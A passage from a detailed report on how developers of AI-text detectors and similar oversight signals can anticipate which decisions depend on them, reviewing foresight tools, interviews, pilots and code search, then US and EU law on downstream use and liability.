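ExploreGen prompts GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to list uses of a technology in 46 areas, such as education and border control. Without the list of areas, the model would mostly return the best-known uses. For each use, GPT-4 gives the area, the purpose, the capability involved, who runs the system and who is subject to it. These details supply the user and part of the decision for a dependency map, but not the rule or the consequence of an error.

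ExploreGen produced 138 uses for facial recognition. Herdel and colleagues compared them with 75 uses they had collected from 97 research articles, and ExploreGen's list covered all but three of the 75 (96%). They also showed the generated uses to 25 developers and compliance specialists, who judged nearly all of them realistic and had rarely come across about half of them at work.

The 96% measures the list's coverage of uses already in print, and GPT-4 may have been trained on descriptions of them. The matching was also generous, so detecting fatigue in people counted as covered because the list included detecting tired drivers. By that standard, "a university checks essays for AI" would match both an anonymous survey of coursework and a misconduct charge. One of the three missing uses was smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. Two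 Harvard students demonstrated something very similar in 2024, using Meta's glasses and a public face-search engine.

Farsight works inside the software people use to write prompts for AI models. It finds news reports of past AI incidents that resemble the prompt, and a language model then proposes uses, the people each use could affect, and harms to those people. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested it with 42 people at Google. Participants first listed harms from an email summariser on their own. They then practised on a toxicity classifier with either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and finally listed harms from an article summariser on their own. The 14 who had practised with Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average than at the start, while the 14 with the written guide listed slightly fewer. Seven raters judged the harms no more likely or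 severe than before, but they agreed with each other too little for this result to mean much.

Farsight sometimes suggested that an HR department might use the toxicity classifier to screen job applicants. Participants usually hadn't expected this use, though something close to it already existed. In 2018, a company called Predictim was scanning babysitters' social media posts and rating the babysitters for bullying and disrespect. The suggestion was still useful because a developer needs to hear about uses it has overlooked, even if they aren't new.

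### Software that starts from a known use

Other tools suggest what could go wrong, but only after the developer describes the use. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a grid that has the people affected in the rows and kinds of error in the columns. Each cell becomes a short story with a missing ending. For example, a system wrongly decides that a job applicant is unqualified, and the ending describes how the applicant might suffer as a result. The researchers asked 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to write the endings.

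This produced 4,113 examples across five scenarios, of which only 7% were nonsense or not really harms. People and the model together named more types of harm than either did alone, with 13.6 per affected group in the hiring scenario compared with about 11 for each separately. Nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that such long lists replace the difficulty of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

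A developer could look for unknown uses by showing people a detector reading, leaving out what happens next, and collecting the uses they come up with. Buçinca and colleagues report in a footnote that when they left out what would happen to the system's output in some pilot runs, both crowd workers and GPT-3 described problematic uses instead of harms. The researchers wanted harms, so they added a use to the story, such as notifying an employee's manager.

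In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) use a similar grid, but its columns are causes of bias. One cause is using a system outside the setting it was designed for, which is close to repurposing. They wrote 40 short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, and 251 students and GPT-4 chose the most likely harms from a list. When the cause was a change of setting, participants chose alienation unusually often for both patients and job applicants. But the statistics are weak, because the pattern of harms differed clearly between causes for only one of eight combinations of field and affected party. Some students also chose violence for scenarios that contained none, and the results are mostly students' impressions, which a recruiter or a doctor might not share.

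In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products, and built a model that ranks the incidents by relevance to a given product. The model combines how similar the incident and product descriptions are with eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. For an email marketing service, it recommended a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A baseline that compared only the descriptions recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

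GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, chose the RiskLens recommendation over the baseline's in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. But the ranking was trained on 50,000 relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so the result partly shows that the ranking had learned GPT-4o's preferences. The researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. In a separate study, 21 participants rated their own risk plans more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group, and sessions lasted up to two hours, so the extra time spent thinking may have helped as much as the software.

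Tang and colleagues also tested the ranking on 150 products from the following twenty months, and GPT-4o preferred it in 85.3% of comparisons. This measures the same preference on newer products and does not test prediction. A test of prediction would check whether the incidents RiskLens recommended for the older products resembled what later went wrong with them.

The five studies measured how many ideas people had, how varied and plausible the ideas were, and which ones a judge preferred. None checked whether a predicted use or harm later occurred. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes the aim of such tools as broadening the range of consequences people consider, and the evidence suggests that they do. A broad list can still omit the one use that leads to someone losing their job. Newer tools don't necessarily solve this problem. The risk prompt in *When and How AI Should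 Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) starts from a "given AI use", so the developer must already know the use.

### Asking the people who decide

A misconduct officer can probably explain in ten minutes whether a detector reading would open a case. It's better to ask the officer about a recent case than to ask "How would you use this?", because they may answer the general question by reciting the official policy. The interviewer asks what the officer knew at each stage of the case, what they did next and what would have changed their mind. The psychologist John Flanagan developed this approach, called the critical incident technique, from research on American military aircrews in the Second World War.

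The developer can then add its signal to the story by asking what the officer would have done if the detector had found a watermark in this essay with a p-value of 0.0001, and if the p-value had been 0.04. The p-value at which the officer's answer changes is the threshold they would use, even if the policy sets a different one.

Staff may ignore a score that their organisation has adopted, or rely on one that no policy mentions. *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, describes American courts where judges and lawyers often ignored or worked around the risk scores the courts had adopted. A developer should therefore talk to people at several points in the process. At a university, these might be a lecturer who sees the score, a panel member who rules on the case and an adviser who helps students appeal. The adviser is the most likely to have heard about false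 positives.

Interviews can easily miss rare uses. If 5% of universities would use a reading to withdraw scholarships, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen universities would do so is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The developer would need to interview 59 universities to get that chance below 5%. A developer that can do only 20 interviews should choose institutions that differ as much as possible, and ask each interviewee what other organisations do.

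### What institutions put in writing

Written records cost less than interviews and cover more institutions, but each kind has gaps.

| Record | What a developer can learn from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook or published policy | The decision, the rule, the penalty and sometimes the appeal | Whether staff follow it |
| Procurement record | Who bought a signal, when, and which features they asked for | What happens after a positive reading |
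| Court filing | How one reading led to one decision, step by step | Cases in which nobody could afford to sue |
| Public register of government AI use | The public body, the tool's purpose and how people review its output | Private organisations and informal use |

A developer can learn a lot from a short policy document. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, published a notice called *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. NIH allowed limited AI help but would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own ideas, and it would use detection technology to find them. If it detected AI after awarding a grant, it could refer the case for a research misconduct investigation, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

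The maker of an AI-text detector could fill in most of a row from this notice. The user is a funding agency, the decision is whether to reject an application or take action over a grant, and a scientist could lose a grant and their reputation because of a false positive. NIH wants to know whether AI did a substantial part of the work, so a flag on an application that a model only translated might be wrong, as with the translated essays. The notice didn't name a detector or a threshold, or explain how an applicant could contest a reading, so the maker could ask NIH about these in an interview.

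Procurement records contain less detail but can reveal a use at an early stage. CalMatters, a news site, reported in 2025 that the California State University system had paid an extra $163,000 that year for Turnitin's AI detector. This identifies a very large user, but a developer would have to look up each campus's misconduct rules to learn how the readings are used. Tender documents can be more revealing because the buyer may state the decision rule in them, for example by asking for a detector to "flag applicants automatically".

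Court filings come later, because someone has to be harmed and then sue, but they can document every step from the AI signal to the decision. In the Hingham High School case, the record showed that Turnitin's flag led the teacher to check the edit history, which became stronger evidence than the flag.

The best-designed public registers collect almost the same information as a dependency map. Public bodies that use the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describe how a tool fits into the wider process, how people review its output, what training staff receive and how someone can appeal. But a register is only useful if officials fill it in. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system in the months since the government announced that central departments must publish these records. Departments have published many more records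 since then.

### Letting a few users in first

A developer that limits access can ask applicants what they plan to do. The conditions on Google's SynthID form establish who an applicant is, not which decisions they will make. Twitter's application for access to its data, introduced in 2018, was more specific. Among other things, it asked whether the applicant would make Twitter content, or information derived from it, available to a government body. A developer of a detector could ask:

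- What was the last case in which you would have wanted this reading, and what did you decide?
- What will happen to the person or the text after a positive result?
- Who else will see the result?
- What other evidence will you have, and can the person respond before you decide?

If an applicant describes its planned use only as "content verification", that is too vague to be useful, and the developer should ask for more detail before granting access. Applicants may also change their plans or lie. For example, Facebook allowed the researcher Aleksandr Kogan to collect users' data through a personality quiz that, according to Facebook, he had presented as academic research. The data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

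The developer can compare each account's stated purpose with how the account is used. If an account that applied to check news articles submits 3,000 texts of about the same length every May, it may belong to someone marking coursework. The developer may have to work from counts and dates alone, because the EU's code of practice limits how much submitted content a detector's provider may keep.

A pilot can also reveal uses that nobody predicted. OpenAI released GPT-3 to a limited group in 2020 and reviewed applications built on it before they went live. Its early work on misuse had focused on disinformation campaigns. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that the misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI could respond to these uses because it still controlled access.

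Pilots are also biased, because volunteers are often more careful than later users and few institutions will expel anyone on the basis of trial software. At the end of the pilot, the developer should ask participants what they would do with the signal if it became permanent. Complaints during the pilot are useful too, but only if the people affected know that someone used a detector. The developer could require pilot institutions to tell them, and could include a question on the complaint form about which decision the reading influenced.

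### Searching public code

Some deployers publish the software that turns a score into an action. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, showed how to search such software for decisions. They started with 12,523 Python projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 16 areas suggested by the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. They kept the 173 that used a popular library for running AI models. In each, they found the line that calls the model and followed the model's output through the program to see what it controlled.

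They found 45 projects in which a model's output drove or directly informed a decision. In 36 of these, no person had to approve the result. One driving project, for example, applied a model's output directly to the throttle and brakes. A medical project, by contrast, paused until a professional confirmed the diagnosis. Twenty-five of the 45 projects appeared to break the terms of use of a model they relied on. The largest group, 14 projects, used OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. A developer therefore can't assume that a use doesn't exist just because its terms prohibit it.

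This finding is tentative because Arshid and colleagues judged the code and the terms themselves, and some projects may be experiments that never affected anyone. Twenty of the 45 only made recommendations, but the researchers included them because bad medical or financial advice can do serious harm.

The maker of a detector could use the same method to search for programs that call its service. The code often contains the threshold, such as an instruction to block a message if the score is above 0.8, which gives the maker a rare chance to see the exact rule a deployer applies. But the method misses organisations that keep their code private, probably including most employers. The search found 93 projects about automated hiring, but only one used the library, and that project made no decisions.

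### Can anyone foresee the uses?

The Collingridge dilemma is a serious objection to all this work. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. US regulators, for example, took years to remove credit ratings from their rules.

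The problem is worse for general-purpose tools. Herdel and colleagues concede that covering every use is practically impossible, because the same use can involve many different people and places. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study of Farsight found imagining uses the hardest part of the exercise, and one said that people often don't discover unusual cases until they work with a system.

However, the uses of an oversight signal are easier to predict than those of a general-purpose tool, because each signal answers a fairly narrow question. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, gave student teams an imaginary product, either a general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviews job candidates. The interview version is meant for hiring decisions, while the general-purpose one could be used for almost anything. A detector of AI text is somewhere in between.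 Many of the decisions it will influence existed before the detector, since universities already punished cheating and editors already rejected manuscripts. The developer can look for people who already want to know whether an AI wrote something.

Some important uses were easy to foresee, such as teachers using OpenAI's free AI-text classifier on students. When OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023, it asked educators for feedback and warned against making the classifier the main basis for a decision. In OpenAI's own published tests, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Those error rates were enough to show that teachers shouldn't use it on students. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

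Other uses became visible later. When Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, developers did not yet train large language models on much of the web, so Jigsaw could hardly have predicted that they would filter training data with toxicity scores. By about 2020, published papers described this use. A developer that checked its map every year would have found it long before the service closed. Nobody could have predicted who the parties would be in the lawsuit over the sale of Twitter, but Botometer's makers might have predicted that someone in a dispute would cite a count of bots as evidence. That prediction would have been specific enough for them to publish advice on what such a count can prove.

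These examples are easy to pick with hindsight, so they don't show what share of uses a developer could have predicted. They do suggest the dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Tantalaki and colleagues describe a related approach, anticipatory governance, in which people explore plausible effects early without claiming to know the future. Limited release fits both approaches, because the developer learns about real uses while it can still change the signal.

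### Scoring the predictions

A developer could test its predictions by writing them down before release and checking them later. Nobody seems to have done this for an oversight signal. The test below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Before release, the team lists the uses it expects, giving the user, decision, rule and consequence for each. It also estimates the probability that at least one institution will adopt each use within a year, and deposits the list with someone outside the company. A year later, researchers who haven't seen the list look for actual uses in policies, code, court filings and interviews. Two other people then compare the expected and actual uses, counting a match only if the kind of user and the decision are both the same. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) offers a model for this comparison because it applies the same labels to companies' statements about AI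 risks and to 1,901 AI incidents.

Suppose the team predicted 40 uses and the researchers found 25, of which the team had predicted 15, or 60%. The team's other 25 predictions may have been wrong, or the researchers may have missed those uses.

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, called capture–recapture, and it can be adapted here. If the researchers found 20 uses in documents and 15 in interviews, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is

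(20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

They know of 25 uses of an estimated 30, so about five are still missing. The team's true score is between 50%, if it predicted none of the missing five, and 67%, if it predicted them all. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but well-known uses are easier to find by either method, so the true total is probably higher than 30.

A single percentage could also hide the most important failures. Predicting seven uses in harmless surveys doesn't make up for missing one that sends people to prison, so the team should report its score for severe harms separately. It should also mark any use it acted to prevent. If the developer expected employers to reject applicants over a reading and refused those employers access, the prediction may look wrong only because the precaution worked.

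The score needs a baseline, such as the score of a list that one employee produces in an hour with a chatbot. If interviews and pilots don't beat that list, especially on severe harms, the developer is wasting its money on them. The comparison has to use a new signal, because a current language model's predictions about the uses of Perspective or Botometer may come from training data that describes what happened. Claude's text watermark would be a good candidate. Its detector is still in private preview, so Anthropic could deposit a list of predictions before giving more people access to the detector.

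## What does the law require a developer to know about downstream use?

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires the developer of an oversight signal to find out which decisions depend on it. Some laws impose that duty for particular uses, such as hiring. Others make a developer liable for harm it knew about or should have expected.

### Asking customers for their purpose

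The strictest model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to control consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681e. Compliance procedures* requires an agency to have each prospective customer identify itself, certify its purpose, and certify that it will use the report for nothing else. Before supplying a first report, the agency must make a reasonable effort to verify the customer's identity and stated purpose. It may not supply a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the customer will use it for a purpose the Act does not permit.

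The duty continues when a report is resold. The reseller must tell the original agency who the end user is and each permitted purpose, and must collect the same certifications from the next buyer. These duties are already law for consumer reports, and Singh and colleagues proposed that companies write similar reporting duties into contracts. The person described can also ask the agency who obtained a report on them in the past two years for employment, or in the past year for other purposes.

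An agency that follows these rules knows the user and the general purpose, which is about half of a dependency map entry. It doesn't learn the user's decision rule, because an employer can certify "employment purposes" without disclosing what in a report leads it to reject someone.

A company can't avoid the Act by not asking how its reports are used. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned the marketers of six background-check apps that they had to comply if they had "reason to believe" that people used their reports for purposes such as hiring. In January 2013 it settled with Filiquarian, which sold apps for searching criminal records. Filiquarian had stated that its reports were not for employment screening, but its advertisements suggested the app to anyone "hiring somebody". The FTC gave the disclaimer little weight and treated the advertisements as evidence of what the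 company expected. It also charged that Filiquarian had no procedures for verifying who its users were and what they wanted the reports for.

### The claim against Eightfold

In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to extend the Act to AI hiring scores. Eightfold, a Californian company, sells recruitment software to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. The plaintiffs allege that the software combines applications with data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then scores each applicant from 0 to 5 for how well they match the job. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and never got an interview.

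The Act defines a consumer report partly by its use. The information must bear on something like a person's character or personal characteristics, and it must be "used or expected to be used" as a factor in deciding whether they are eligible for credit, insurance or a job. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the match score fits this definition. If it does, then before supplying a score, Eightfold should have had each employer certify that it had told applicants about the report and obtained their permission, and that it would give them a copy and a chance to correct it before rejecting them.

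According to National Law Review, the applicants need to show only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the procedures, not that any score was wrong or biased. A wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, which could add up to an enormous sum across a large class of applicants.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that customers provided. In April, the company argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses such data for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). By then the case had moved from a state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). On 1 October, Mills still described the question as open (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment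 Law*, 2026).

The applicants have lost one source of support. Built In reports that in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also enforces the Act, rescinded its 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores. The guidance said that a company producing such scores could be "assembling" or "evaluating" consumer information if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the report. The Act didn't change, so a court can still reach the same conclusion.

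Even if the applicants win, they might get only the underlying data from Eightfold and have to rely on the employer's copy of the report for their scores. An agency must show people the information in their files, but the Act excludes "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" from that duty.

An AI-text detector resembles a credit bureau less than Eightfold does. When an employer submits a cover letter for a reading, the developer uses no outside data about the applicant and can argue that the reading describes a document, not a person. That argument would be weaker if the developer advertised the detector as a test of applicants' honesty, and weaker still if it kept a list of flagged applicants and shared it with other employers.

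### When the maker of a score makes the decision

European data protection law can treat a company that produces a score as having made a decision based on that score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

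The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-634/21. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

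The Court worried that applicants would be less protected if only the bank counted as making a decision, because they could ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, the bureau needs one of the GDPR's three grounds for automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person may also be entitled to human review and to contest the decision. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that the person must get an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

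Under this ruling, a producer's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. If one bank treats the score as a minor factor and another rejects everyone below 90%, the same calculation may count as a decision in the second case but not in the first. SCHUFA can't tell which duties it has without learning how each lender uses the score, although Article 22 doesn't expressly require it to ask.

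The reasoning could apply to AI detectors. In 2017 the Court held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, so a named student's essay probably is too. If a university automatically fails every essay that scores above a threshold, it draws strongly on the detector's score. But SCHUFA calculated scores from its own files and for its own business, whereas a detector company might process essays solely on the university's instructions. The GDPR would then normally treat the company as a processor working for the university, and the SCHUFA ruling didn't settle whether a processor can make the decision. The Court also didn't specify how much independent review a panel must do before it no longer "draws strongly" on a score.

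### Purpose and misuse under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider (roughly, the developer) intends for it. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose. A company that excludes hiring in its documentation but advertises to recruiters therefore has the same problem as Filiquarian.

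The Act's strictest duties relevant to detectors apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, and several could cover a detector.

| Use of a detector | Closest use in Annex III | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An employer screens cover letters | Analysing and filtering job applications | Well |
| A university checks coursework | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, or evaluating learning outcomes | Unclear: coursework may not be a test, and a misconduct check may not be an evaluation of learning |
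| Police check whether a recording is fake | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution | Well |
| A newsroom checks a picture | None | The use isn't high-risk |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed deepfake detection by police as a separate high-risk use. Legislators removed that entry, so whether police use of a detector counts as high-risk now depends on the broader entry about evidence.

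The Act doesn't treat every listed use as high-risk. It exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A detector used only to set the order in which an editor reads applications might qualify, but not if its flags lead to rejection. The provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption, which it can hardly do without knowing what happens after a flag.

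Some watermark detectors may fall outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce outputs such as predictions, and a program that only compares word choices with a secret key may be closer to ordinary statistics. A trained classifier such as Pangram's is more clearly an AI system.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and to evaluate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Treating a recruitment screening score as proof of dishonesty would probably count. After release, the provider must collect information on how the system performs.

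Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, who it may affect, how it could harm those people and how the deployer will respond if it does. A developer that asked these customers for their assessments would get much of its dependency map.

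But Article 9 requires a developer to consider foreseeable misuse only if the system counts as high-risk, which depends largely on its intended purpose. Suppose a company describes its detector as a tool for checking web articles, and employers start using it to reject applicants. Even if this misuse was easy to foresee, Article 9 didn't require the company to look for it, because checking web articles isn't high-risk. The Act is therefore weakest when a system is repurposed, which is also when a dependency map is most useful.

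Article 25 partly fills this gap by moving the provider's duties to any deployer or other party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. In this example, the employer might have to manage risks, write technical documentation and arrange the required assessment. The original company stops being the provider for that use, but it must cooperate and share the necessary information unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

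This protects a developer that writes precise exclusions but puts a heavy burden on deployers. A small firm that runs cover letters through a web page probably does not know that it may have become a provider. It is also debatable whether using a tool for something else changes its "intended purpose", because the Act defines that term by what the original provider intended.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Article 50 duty to mark AI output kept its original date, according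 to Cobalt, so developers are putting watermarks into text more than a year before anyone has to manage the risks of using a detector in hiring.

Colorado, the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, has since replaced it. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires notice and disclosure instead of risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

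### Defective products and unsupported claims

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that it never thought of a use it should have expected.

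However, most people harmed by a false flag won't benefit, because the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. Lost income, discrimination and damage to reputation don't qualify by themselves. An applicant who loses a job because of a detector has no claim, but one who develops diagnosed depression might, if they can prove that the detector was defective and caused it. A developer could also argue that the software worked properly and only the information was wrong. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that wrong advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product under the old directive, after a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes.

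In the United States, the FTC has acted against Workado, the maker of an AI-text detector. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate and said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, and independent tests found the detector 53% accurate on general content, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

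The final order of August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence and tell customers about the settlement.

The order doesn't require Workado to ask its customers anything. But a general claim of 98% accuracy suggests that the detector works on whatever the customer wants to check. A company has to know what that material is to support such a claim. Otherwise, it has to limit the claim to the material it has tested. This requirement doesn't protect anyone from a developer that makes an accurate, narrow claim and then watches customers use the detector for something else.

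### Negligent misstatement

The law of negligent misstatement deals most directly with what a speaker knows about the people who rely on a statement. It developed largely from cases about professionals whose reports reached people who had not hired them.

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers and had them send a copy of their certificate to the buyer. The certificate overstated the weight, and the buyer paid too much. New York's highest court held the weighers liable although the buyer had no contract with them. The weighers knew the buyer would rely on the certificate for this sale, and they had been hired for that purpose.

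Nine years later, the same court decided *Ultramares v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had audited a rubber importer and supplied 32 certified copies of a balance sheet showing a net worth of more than $1 million. The importer was insolvent. Touche knew that the importer would show the copies to banks and other lenders, but not which ones or for what loans. Ultramares, a lender, relied on a copy and lost money. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who had written the decision about the beans, ruled that the auditors were not liable to Ultramares for negligence, though they could still be liable for fraud. He reasoned that otherwise one careless mistake could make an accountant liable to an unlimited number of people for an unlimited amount.

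Britain's House of Lords focused on the purpose of the audit in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million. It later claimed that Fidelity had made a loss. The Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law required an audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's management, not so that investors could decide whether to buy more shares. The auditors would normally have owed a duty only if they had known that their statement would reach Caparo, or a definite group that included it, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that Caparo would probably rely on it.

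Many American states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American law. Under this section, a supplier who carelessly gives false information in the course of business is liable for financial loss suffered by a limited group of people whom the supplier intends to guide, or to whom the supplier knows a customer intends to pass the information. The loss must come from a transaction that the supplier intended to influence or knew the customer intended to influence, or from a substantially similar one.

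Suppose a plagiarism company tells the developer of a watermark detector that it will pass readings to university misconduct offices. The developer then knows who will rely on the readings and for what decision. If the developer miscalculates the p-values, and a university has to compensate a student it wrongly expelled as a result, the university may have a claim against the developer. An editor who finds the same detector on a public web page and rejects a manuscript because of its reading has a much weaker claim.

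These rules protect the person who relies on the statement, but a false flag mainly harms the person it describes. American courts have disagreed about that person's rights in drug-testing cases, which closely resemble AI detection. In *SmithKline Beecham v. Doe* (1995), a company withdrew a job offer after a laboratory found opiates in a woman's urine, which she attributed to poppy seed muffins. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that the laboratory had no duty to warn her or the employer that poppy seeds could cause a positive result. Like a watermark reading on a student's translated essay, the laboratory's reading was probably correct but had an innocent explanation.

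In *Landon v. Kroll Laboratory Specialists* (2013), New York's highest court let a man on probation sue a laboratory over a positive cannabis test. He alleged that it had used a lower threshold than the test's manufacturer recommended and had not confirmed the result with a second method. The court reasoned that the laboratory was in the best position to prevent such errors and that a person on probation could lose their freedom because of a false positive. The laboratory knew it was testing people on probation, so it could easily foresee whom an error would harm. A detector company that knows a misconduct office will use its readings is in a similar position, though no court has to extend the ruling that far.

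### Does a dependency map create liability?

A company lawyer might conclude from *Ultramares* and *Caparo* that it is safer not to ask who will rely on a reading. If liability depends on that knowledge, an injured customer's lawyer could demand the dependency map and use an entry such as "employers reject applicants" to show the jury that the company knew about that use.

This worry is justified for negligent misstatement, but much less so for the other rules.

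| Rule | What matters about downstream use | Does it help the developer not to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Whether the company has reason to believe that customers use its reports for hiring, credit or similar decisions | Rarely. Its own advertisements can be enough |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | How strongly recipients draw on the score | No. The developer could break the law without realising it |
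| AI Act | The stated purpose and, for high-risk systems, foreseeable misuse | Sometimes, if the stated purpose isn't high-risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Reasonably foreseeable use | No |
| US law on deceptive claims | Whether the evidence covers the uses that the claim implies | No |
| Negligent misstatement | Usually, what the developer knew about the recipients and their purpose | Often |

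Even for negligent misstatement, a map of downstream uses adds less liability than the lawyer might fear. Expecting that employers may use a detector is different from knowing that a particular customer will pass its readings to a limited group for a particular decision. Touche expected lenders to see its 32 copies and still defeated the negligence claim. To be liable, the developer must also have been careless, and the injured customer must have had good reason to rely on the reading.

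A clear warning makes a negligence claim harder to prove. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank gave a careless reference for a customer's finances but stated that it accepted no responsibility. The House of Lords held that negligent statements could create liability, but that the disclaimer protected the bank. Later British legislation requires many such disclaimers to be reasonable. A developer's warning, like a model card, should name the decision it concerns, so the developer must consider that decision beforehand.

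Ignorance may also fail as a defence in some American states. In 1983 New Jersey's supreme court held accountants liable to anyone they should reasonably have expected to rely on an audit for a proper business purpose. The state legislature narrowed that rule in 1995, but the ruling shows that judges can base liability on what someone should have known instead of what they knew.

The lawyer is right about a map that records that a use could ruin innocent people, if the company then changes nothing and keeps selling to those customers. That record is worse for the company than no record, because it could support a claim that the company acted recklessly, which can bring higher damages. The statutory damages sought from Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act apply only to wilful violations, and the US Supreme Court has held that these include reckless ones. A developer should therefore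 record what it did about each serious use, and why.

Companies sometimes have their lawyers direct this work to keep it confidential. Legal privilege protects advice and communications made to obtain it, but not the facts, so an engineer may still have to testify about how customers use the detector. Deployers also can't learn about risks from a map that is kept confidential. It would be more sensible to ask lawyers for advice on a few difficult rows and let the rest of the company use the map.

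A developer has strong legal reasons to find out which decisions will depend on its signal if it is willing to act on what it learns. A developer that intends to ignore the findings can sometimes gain by not looking, which is a defect in the law of misstatement and in the AI Act's reliance on stated purposes.

### Who should be responsible?

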